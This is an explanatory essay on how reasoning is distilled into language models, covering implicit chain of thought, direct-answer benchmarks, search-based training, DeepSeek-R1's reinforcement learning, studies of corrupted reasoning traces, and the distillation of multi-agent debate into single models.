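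Many computations that look serial have a faster parallel form. Suppose a list links A to B, B to C, and so on, and the task is to find the entry ten links from A. A network could first find where two links lead from every entry, then combine those results to cover four links, then eight. This takes about four rounds instead of ten. So the number of steps a person would write down is only an upper bound on the depth the problem requires.

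Grade-school problems take two to eight steps, and 80 layers should be enough for that even without shortcuts, so the serial limit alone can't explain the 7.1 percent. More likely, final answers provided too little guidance during training. Research on implicit chain of thought supports this explanation. Its methods try to move written reasoning into a model's internal computation by giving the model more guidance than the answer alone.

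In an early version, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a separate student to match internal vectors that represented a teacher's reasoning steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used a simpler method. They trained a model to write out all of its steps, then repeatedly removed a few tokens from the beginning of the reasoning and retrained it until only the answer was left, so each stage added only a little internal work. With this schedule GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, multiplied two nine-digit numbers without written steps with up to 99 percent accuracy, while ordinary training on answers could not get beyond four digits. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory allows this, but the model did not learn the method from answers alone.

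They also trained Mistral 7B, which is about a tenth the size of Llama-2-70B, to solve more than half of the GSM8K problems directly. Yu and colleagues note that the method greatly improves on training without it but still does not match written reasoning. The comparison with Yu and colleagues' result is imperfect because the two experiments used different models and training data. But it suggests that a student can learn at least part of a procedure that fails to transfer when the student is trained only on final answers.

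### What newer models solve without writing

By 2026 the leading models could answer most grade-school math problems directly, without any publicly described training procedure aimed at GSM8K. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports tests of two OpenAI models with their reasoning turned off ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). On a newer set of problems written to match GSM8K, GPT-5.5 answered 84 percent correctly and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 97 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 39 percent on competition mathematics and 34 percent on chess puzzles, while Astra scored 77 and 78 percent. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, but was still weak on some puzzles with many interlocking constraints, solving 31 percent of Sudoku puzzles and 15 percent of KenKen puzzles.

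The tests compare tasks by how long they would take a person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's was about 3 minutes. According to Subramani, who ran his own tests of Astra, the horizon had previously doubled about once a year.

Astra's horizon is hard to measure because it scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, so there is little data on where its success begins to fall. Fitting the usual curve gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, and their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A critic objected that the imaginary failures largely determine the upper end of the range, and that Astra might well solve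 some two-hour tasks. The lower end is more certain. The horizon for 80 percent success is only about a minute and a half, so even this model is unreliable when it answers much longer tasks directly.

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many sequential steps it needs. Subramani tested this by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on questions that chain several facts together. He told the models to answer in their first token and checked that they had used no hidden reasoning tokens. One group of questions describes a city whose airport is named after an inventor, then asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The descriptions of the city become more and more roundabout.

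| How the question describes the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The two middle rows are based on 50 attempts each and the others on 20, so the difference between 70 and 62 percent could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol. People who know the facts can answer in under two minutes, far less than Astra's estimated time horizon, so the long horizon seems to come mainly from tasks that allow more parallel work. Subramani wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra probably hadn't seen them in training.

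A test with filler tokens supports the same conclusion. In the study that estimated Astra's horizon, researchers also added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question. These tokens contain no information about the problem, and because the model does not write them, they add no sequential steps, but they give every layer more positions at which to compute. With 500 of them, Astra's direct accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77 to 89 percent. Accuracy on other benchmarks rose little or not at all, and on one strategic reasoning benchmark it fell by up to 14 points. At least for mathematics, then, the accuracy of Astra's direct answers was limited partly by how much it could compute in parallel.

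The number of layers can also vary. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", or looped transformers. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains the method using a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B. It runs its 22 layers on the text, then runs them again on the result, so it performs 44 steps with the weights of 22. Another model runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. Looping saves memory for weights, but it takes about as much computation as a conventional network with the same number of steps.

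OpenAI has not confirmed the report about Astra. Its chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, a modest increase in depth came with a much larger increase in direct-answer ability. Subramani suggests that looping may be especially useful for chains of facts. A conventional network may retrieve the first fact only after it has passed the layers that store the second, whereas a looped network goes through those layers again. It also passes back its full internal state, which holds far more information than the 15 or so bits in a written token.

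According to Subramani, OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. He finds this unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must be doing the extra steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some support to both views. It reports that direct-answer ability improves with some changes in architecture, and also as the perplexity of a base model, one trained only to predict text, falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better answers without written reasoning, and argues that all leading laboratories should publish this relationship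 for their models.

The limits of distillation therefore depend on the student as well as the procedure. Llama-2 could not learn grade-school arithmetic from final answers, but a model with better pretraining may already carry out most of the steps internally and need only practice to do so reliably. By then there is also less to gain, since a scaffold can hardly improve on 97 percent. Distilling into direct answers is most useful on tasks that a model solves with written steps but often fails without them, which for Astra include long chains of rare facts. However, none of these tests distilled a scaffold. They measure finished models, whose training data may have included a great deal of written reasoning, so they can't show how much of Astra's direct ability came from practice on solved problems and how much from better prediction of ordinary text.

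## Search written out as reasoning

Llama-2 did not learn to solve word problems from final answers alone, but a model can also learn to write out the steps, which can include failed attempts, checks and restarts. In 2023, this kind of search mostly took place in programs that called a model many times. By early 2025, models were doing this search in their own reasoning text.

### Search run by outside code

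In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a scaffold that searches over partial solutions written by GPT-4. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The search takes three rounds, one for each arithmetic operation. In each round the scaffold asks GPT-4 to propose next operations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. For each proposal, it then asks GPT-4 three times to rate reaching 24 from the remaining numbers as certain, possible or impossible. The control code keeps the five best candidates. GPT-4 makes all the proposals and judgments, but the code decides which candidates to explore and which to abandon.

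The scaffold solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard games. GPT-4 solved 4 percent with a single chain of thought, and 9 percent when Yao and colleagues took the most common answer from 100 chains. About 60 percent of the chains had already failed at the first operation. Even with a perfect judge picking the best of 100 chains for every game, the success rate would have been only 49 percent. The scaffold still solved 45 percent when it kept just one candidate per round, so choosing well at each step accounted for more than half of the improvement over a single chain, and keeping alternatives accounted for the rest.

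### Training on records of a search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on entire searches written out as text. The searches were for Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with targets from 10 to 100. Twelve simple, hand-coded search strategies produced 500,000 records, each listing the numbers still available, the operations tried and the moves back to earlier positions. In one record, the program has to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. It writes out 30 partial solutions before it returns to one of the earliest and finds that 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

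The researchers trained one small model from scratch on these records and another on clean solutions to the same problems. Only 57 percent of the search records reached the target, so the first model saw far fewer correct answers. It still solved 51.3 percent of new problems, compared with 25.7 percent for the model trained on clean solutions. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result, a proof that a model trained only on the shortest correct paths learns no backtracking.

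The student solved slightly fewer problems than the search programs did on average. Its task was harder because the programs used ordinary code for arithmetic, while the student did its own and made about two errors per search. It did not settle on any one of the twelve strategies. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further on its own attempts, rewarding correct ones, which raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 points. After this training, it solved about 4 percent of a set of hard problems that none of the twelve strategies had solved.

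This student kept the search almost intact, and with practice went a little beyond it. But like the chess model that wrote out its search trees, it learned a procedure that researchers had already programmed, and nobody has such a program for most kinds of reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

DeepSeek first tried to repeat AlphaGo Zero's loop with a language model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers divided answers into parts, ran Monte Carlo tree search over them with a value model as guide, and trained both models on the results. The search improved answers when the model was in use, but training on the results did not keep improving the model. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and when the researchers limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre ones. They also struggled to train a value model to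 judge unfinished answers. They do not claim that the approach can never work.

A simpler method did work. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and prompted it to write its reasoning and then an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded those with a correct answer in the right format. The program checked mathematics against a reference answer and code against test cases, and gave no reward for the reasoning itself.

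Training then scored each attempt against its group of 16 by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct attempts then score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question.

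Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024. Its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one example, it was solving an equation by squaring both sides, then stopped and went through the problem again from the beginning. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200, so the longer limit may partly explain the increase.

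DeepSeek did not give R1-Zero any search records to copy, but the base model's training data may have contained some reasoning of this kind. DeepSeek says its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a control, it applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for a version given ordinary instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning in a model that was not trained on a reasoning model's output, although this comparison covers only scores, not how often the models checked their work.

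The Countdown student copied its search procedure, while R1-Zero rediscovered something similar because it led to correct answers more often. A model can rediscover a procedure that nobody has written down, but its training needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because they lacked such a check.

The search that R1-Zero rediscovered also differs from one run by outside code. In *Tree of Thoughts*, the program always considers and evaluates several options, whereas R1-Zero does so only when its weights make that likely. Outside code can still improve results. The finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems in one attempt and 86.7 percent with a majority vote over many attempts.

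### Copying DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. To make R1, DeepSeek selected correct, readable samples of this reasoning, had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style, and used them as training examples before further reinforcement learning. As a result, R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mostly reflects its own choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

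DeepSeek then trained six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, only to predict the text of about 800,000 samples produced during R1's development. Roughly 600,000 of the samples contained reasoning that led to a correct answer. The model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. A base model of the same size scored 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any distillation, so at this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

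The students gained more on some benchmarks than on others. The smallest scored 28.9 percent on AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more knowledge, it scored 33.8 percent, below GPT-4o's 49.9 percent.

### What happens when the reasoning is corrupted

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what students learn from such text. They took 4,618 correct solutions written by QwQ, a reasoning model, and damaged them in different ways. Some versions changed the content of the steps, while others changed which steps appeared and in what order. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the same company, on each version and tested every copy on four mathematics benchmarks.

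| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct reasoning, undamaged | 66.3% |
| Reasoning that led to wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
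| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues found that student models could learn from reasoning full of false arithmetic, but learned nothing useful from correct steps in a random order. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and its content hardly does. This makes sense if the students can already do arithmetic and algebra, and mainly need to learn to connect many steps, return to an earlier point and try something else.

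The results better support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. Damaging a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4 points, about as much as most of the damage to content did, so the two kinds of damage differ only with heavier damage. Content also mattered a great deal once every digit was random. And some of the gaps depend on very few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, and the student trained on wrong answers solved three fewer than the student trained on correct reasoning, which accounts for most of the 3.2-point gap between their averages.

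Students trained on the damaged versions also appeared to reason carefully. When all the steps were in random order, over 92 percent of the student's responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". With two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used words like "Wait" 45 times as often as the original model but was less accurate. Distillation added these behaviors, since neither the teacher nor the original model opened its answers with a correction.

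### Skills that the base model already has

A student may also learn so quickly because it already has most of the skills. Li and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem from the untrained models and had a perfect judge pick the best. One answer from a trained student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 from the same model before training. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10 percent of hard Olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the training.

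Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea more directly by changing the internal state of base models. They first sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind they found a vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its internal state. The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add, but the base model still wrote the text.

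For models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, intervening on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. One base model with 32 billion weights went from 69.5 to 95.5 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 97.2 percent for its reasoning counterpart. In two of the models, choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20 to 28 percent of the gap, so the timing of each kind of step matters.

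For students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same method closed only 11 percent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also changes the skills. This would help explain why DeepSeek's distilled model did so much better than a same-size model trained with reinforcement learning alone. But they acknowledge that their vectors may be bad at capturing the changes from distillation. R1's reasoning also has a distinctive style, which a handful of vectors might not reproduce even if the model already had the underlying skills.

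*Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) reports that distilling a strong reasoning model directly into a weaker ordinary one often fails because the teacher's written reasoning is too complex for the student to follow. The teacher's short solutions are no better, because the teacher does much of the work internally and leaves out steps the student needs. Jiang and colleagues therefore train the student in two stages, first to solve problems with little writing and then to write out its reasoning. On difficult mathematics benchmarks, this beat training in a single stage.

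DeepSeek's success with small students seems to contradict this, but the amount of training text may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues saw little improvement in Llama-3.1-8B after training it on 17,000 examples. DeepSeek trained the same model on 800,000, and it scored 50.4 percent on AIME.

### Checks that do not correct anything

Writing "let me check" is useful only if the check can change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching their first answer and found that over 90 percent of their reflections confirmed it. In most cases, less than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures exclude errors that a model corrected before reaching its first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) included rechecks of intermediate results and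 also found that rechecking rarely led to a correction.

Distillation can add to the problem because the student copies how often its teacher appears to check its work, whether or not the checking helps. Distillation can also remove checking. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the base model Qwen3-8B backtracked at least once in every response. After it was trained on 40,000 samples from Kimi K3, only 10.6 percent of which contained backtracking, it backtracked in 12.6 percent of its responses. Kimi K3 had little reason to backtrack because it had been told to be concise and given the correct product. The student learned to write the same way, though it will not be given the correct product.

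*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained students on written records of searches for solutions to puzzles such as cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for unknown digits. Every type of model in the study learned to write a verdict on each attempt, but the verdict did not depend on the evidence the model had just written down. The paper's explanation is that no chain of forward steps leads to the hidden digits, so a solver has to guess, test and go back, and ordinary reasoning text does not keep track of where the search stands. In the Countdown records, by contrast, every step restated the numbers still available, which may be why that student could learn to search.

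Final scores can hide faulty reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked each reasoning step of students distilled on medical questions. The students chose the right answer more often than before distillation, but more of their steps were wrong. The error rate rose for every kind of step, including those that revise an earlier claim, in most cases by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points. Many of the faulty steps looked plausible. For example, a step might point to the right disease but rule out another for a false reason.

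Reinforcement learning is better at making checks useful, because a check that never helps earns no reward. *BODHI* (2026) inserted an unrelated step into half-finished mathematical solutions and measured how often models still reached the right answer. In all four model families, the version trained with reinforcement learning recovered more often than its distilled counterpart, by 4 to 7 percent in three of them and 29 percent in the fourth. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left total backtracking about the same but shifted it toward problems the model could solve, with about 12 percent less on failed attempts. Training on worked examples reduced backtracking on both successful and failed attempts.

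Recordings of a teacher also leave out the student's own mistakes, so the student gets little practice in catching them. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), the student therefore writes a solution first, and a stronger teacher then finds and repairs the errors in it.

*Project Aletheia* (2026) similarly trained small models, but on only 496 logic-puzzle solutions that included contradictions and their repair. These were the only students in the experiment that ever detected and fixed a conflict, and they did so in only 5 percent of cases.

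## Debate among several models trained into one

Reasoning models that check their own work usually confirm their first answer, so researchers have had several models check one another. In multi-agent debate, a few copies of a language model, called agents, answer the same question separately. Each agent then reads the others' reasoning and can revise its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the agents agree, the control code returns the most common answer.

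For example, three agents are asked how far a car travels in 90 minutes at 60 kilometers per hour. Two answer 90 kilometers, while the third multiplies 60 by 90 and answers 5,400. After reading the other solutions, the third agent can identify its mistake, which was not converting minutes to hours. The exchange does harm if two agents made the mistake and the third switches from the correct answer to theirs.

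Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls. Because each agent reads what all the others wrote, the amount of text to process can grow with the square of the number of agents. A student model that gave equally good answers alone would avoid most of this computation.

### Students of a five-agent debate

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained single models on records of debates. In most of their experiments, five copies of Qwen3-32B debated each question for up to three rounds. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Another model compared every final answer with the known correct one, and the researchers kept only the agents whose final answers were correct.

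Among these, they prioritized agents that started with a wrong step and corrected it after reading the others' criticism. These agents' records show how to recover from mistakes, which is missing when trainers keep only error-free successes. The finished dataset had about 342,000 questions and 2 million reasoning traces.

The researchers trained students on these records in three ways. In the simplest, the student learned to predict the text of one correct trace per question. Another used up to three correct traces per question, which a larger model had picked because they solved the problem in different ways, for example by breaking it down in a different order.

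The most elaborate method used reinforcement learning with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. This model learned to score steps that fit the agents' consensus above conflicting steps from other traces. The student was then trained by comparing its solutions in groups, as DeepSeek did for R1, but with rewards based on the steps instead of only the final answer.

The students improved by an average of 4.8 percent over the same models before training, but still scored slightly below the debate itself. They gained an average of 4 to 6 percent on the kind of question they had trained on and 1 to 3 percent on other kinds. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, for students trained on GSM8K debates by Qwen3-32B and, for comparison, students trained on the correct answers without any reasoning.

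| Student | Before training | Answers only | One trace | Diverse traces | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

Training on answers alone made every student except Gemma-7B worse, much as Llama-2 failed to learn arithmetic from final answers. Reinforcement learning with step rewards improved all five students, but four gained less than 2 points. Diverse traces helped four students more than step rewards did, but made the strongest one slightly worse.

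On the medical questions, by contrast, training on the correct answers alone beat the best debate method by about 5 to 6 points for the three weakest students and did about equally well for the other two. These questions depend mostly on medical knowledge, so a record of how agents argued adds little.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from debate. Most students learned from a much larger model, whose reasoning might have helped them without any discussion, as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning helped its students. The cleanest test uses the same model as debater and student. When Qwen3-8B learned from debates among its own copies, step rewards raised its GSM8K accuracy from 88.17 to 88.42 percent, about three more questions out of 1,319, and the other two methods lowered it. Qwen3-8B also reportedly made small gains when trained on records from a system whose agents answer separately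 and then vote, with no discussion.

A judge model's average rating of how well solutions checked their intermediate results rose from 2.41 for the untrained model to 4.07 after training with step rewards. Instead of one agent checking another, a student now checked its own work in writing. The ratings do not show whether these checks caught errors.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the student may sometimes learn something simpler than debating, such as stopping once it has an answer. The question asks for the total number of eggs of four colors. In the debate, all five agents did the same calculation and correctly got 27, so there was no disagreement to learn from. The untrained model also got 27, but then insisted that the answer should be 24 and repeated its calculation over and over, while the student calculated 27 and stopped.

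### Training on the majority's answer

AgentArk needs known correct answers to select its records. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces MACA, a method that doesn't need them. Three copies of a small model debate for two rounds, and the majority answer is treated as correct. Training then raises the probability of the reasoning that led to that answer and lowers the probability of the reasoning that led to other answers.

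Four models with 2 to 8 billion weights were tested on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest and smallest models, each with the version of the method that worked better overall for it.

| Model and test | One copy, before | Debate, before | One copy, after | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 32.8 | 46.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
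| Llama-8B, MathQA | 29.7 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 32.4 | 20.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 49.6 | 45.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 5.0 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.6 |

After training, a single copy of Llama-8B outscored the original three-agent debate on all three tests. Qwen-2B came close on two of them but did not match the debate. Across the four models and three tests, a single trained copy beat the original debate in 6 of 12 cases. The models had absorbed much of the benefit of debating, but a debate among trained copies outscored a single trained copy in every case.

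The scores are low partly because Samanta and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens and sampled with a lot of randomness. Part of the improvement comes from learning to finish within the limit. In Qwen-2B's debates on GSM8K, the share of responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8 to 0.6 percent. But they report that the gains persist without the limit, and that training on known correct answers gives similar results.

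They also provide better evidence than AgentArk that discussion matters. Training Llama-8B on the debates raised its accuracy on MATH by 17.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for training it on a simple vote among separate answers. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, where debates added 18.2 points and votes added 12.9, and Qwen-2B did slightly better with one form of training on simple votes than with training on debates.

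If most agents share a mistake, MACA's training reinforces it. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method could amplify a model's existing biases and that it requires a model good enough for its majority to be worth following.

### A student made of two models

In *SMAGDi*, Aluru, Malik and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve more of a debate's structure. Their system had five copies of Llama-3.1-8B play a lawyer, a scientist, a mathematician, an ethicist and a historian. The agents debated for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, the system took a vote that gave more weight to agents that had done better on the training questions.

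The researchers turned each debate into a graph, an approach *MAGDi* (2024) introduced. Each point in the graph is a response, labeled correct or incorrect, and lines connect it to the earlier responses that influenced it. The student learned to predict text, to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, and to score sound reasoning above unsound reasoning. It consists of two models with 3 billion weights each. One breaks a question into smaller questions, and the other answers them.

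| System | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Five-agent debate | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| One 8B model with fine-tuning | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| SMAGDi student, two 3B models | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| One 3B model trained with *MAGDi* | 68.3% | 64.0% |
| One 3B model with fine-tuning | 67.9% | 62.4% |

Aluru and colleagues emphasize that the student retained 88 percent of the debate's accuracy with about a seventh of its weights. That figure overstates how much the student retained, because guessing already scores 50 percent on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions and 25 percent on MMLU's four-option questions. The student retained about 72 percent of the debate's advantage over guessing on StrategyQA and 80 percent on MMLU.

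The student also did worse than one of the 8B models alone, so a user who can run that model would have no reason to choose the student. The student's lead over the other small models is hard to interpret because it is twice their size and still uses a small scaffold to pass questions between its two halves. The results come from a single run.

Other researchers report that students can match a full debate. In *Latent Agents* (2026), Yi, Mueller and Lee trained a model to write out a whole debate by itself, then used rewards and a length limit to make it keep the debate internal. Across several models and benchmarks, this matched or beat a real debate while using up to 93 percent fewer tokens. In *Mixture of Debaters* (2026), Liang and colleagues built the debate into the model's architecture and beat ordinary multi-agent systems on tasks that combine text and images, using 87 percent fewer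 tokens.

### What a vote needs

The members of a group also make different mistakes, and a student's average score does not show whether it has kept this property. Suppose three agents each answer 70 percent of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. If the agents always fail on the same questions, the vote fails on those questions too, and its accuracy stays at 70 percent.

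Copies of one model may make mostly different mistakes or mostly the same ones. If a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its samples will contain different mistakes, and voting will correct many of them. A model that always gets the same 70 percent of questions right and the rest wrong has the same average accuracy, but voting among its copies doesn't improve it.

Most models fall in between. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.3, eight voters count as only about 2.6. The paper describes trying, unsuccessfully, to make the errors less alike on competition mathematics by giving each voter its own strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards.

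A student that learns the majority's answers can in principle reach 78.4 percent accuracy in one attempt. If three such students still made independent errors, a vote among them would be right 88 percent of the time. But students that learned from the same group tend to make the same errors. *Augur* (2026) proves that when every student reproduces the teacher's answer, their majority is right exactly as often as the teacher, so in this example the second vote would stay at 78.4 percent.

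A single answer from the student also lacks the agents' votes, which would help a user see which answers to check. On yes-or-no questions, the three independent agents all agree 37 percent of the time (34.3 percent all right and 2.7 percent all wrong), and an answer they agree on is correct about 93 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

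Researchers noticed this loss before language models became common. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, pointed out that students trained on the average prediction of a group of networks lose the group's diversity and the good measure of uncertainty it provides. They gave the student one output head for each member of the group. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, found that ordinary distillation of image classifiers did not transfer this diversity well. They improved on it by training the student on altered inputs where the members disagreed.

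### How alike students become

Samanta and colleagues found that all three copies of Qwen-2B gave the same answer in 13.4 percent of GSM8K debates before training and 43.4 percent after. The method is partly meant to increase agreement, and the model also became much more accurate. Training raised the chance that at least one of 20 sampled answers was right by 22.4 points on MATH, and voting among samples still helped. So the model did not simply settle on one answer per question, although unanimity among its copies is now weaker evidence than unanimity among independent agents.

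*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) tested 20 students that had the same starting weights and learned from the same outputs of one teacher. Their answers stayed close to the teacher's, and having 20 students instead of one added almost no variety. Distillation did preserve the randomness within each model, since several answers sampled from a single student varied slightly more than the teacher's own. The identical starting weights and training text made the similarity between students nearly certain, so the result is weaker evidence about students that differ in either.

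Other work has found that voting helps less as training makes a model's answers more uniform. *Diversity Matters* (2026) took 16 answers per question from each of seven models that handle images and text. The more the answers depended on one another, the less voting improved accuracy, and large, heavily optimized models gained very little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes earlier research in which the benefit of voting shrank as a model improved by training on its own solutions. Some of that decline would happen even if the answers stayed equally varied, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct.

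The original groups may have less diversity to lose than the example with three independent agents suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but a majority vote reached only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a vote among three models beat the best of the three in only about 10 percent of combinations, even though in every combination the other members answered some questions the best one missed.

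Debate can make agents more alike. According to *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that interact converge on similar behavior and make more of the same errors. In simulated hiring, one biased agent made the others biased, and they stayed biased after the researchers removed that agent. Using new random seeds or mixing different models barely helped. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes cases in which agents proposed quite different solutions, but the variety disappeared when another agent combined them. A student trained only on the outcome of such a discussion would never see the alternatives. AgentArk preserves some alternatives by using several correct traces per question, but its filter removes all reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

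### Dialogue within one model's reasoning

Single models can also write text that resembles a debate without being trained on one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with instruction-tuned models that share their base models but had not learned to reason at length. The models worked on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviors in each text: asking and then answering a question, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

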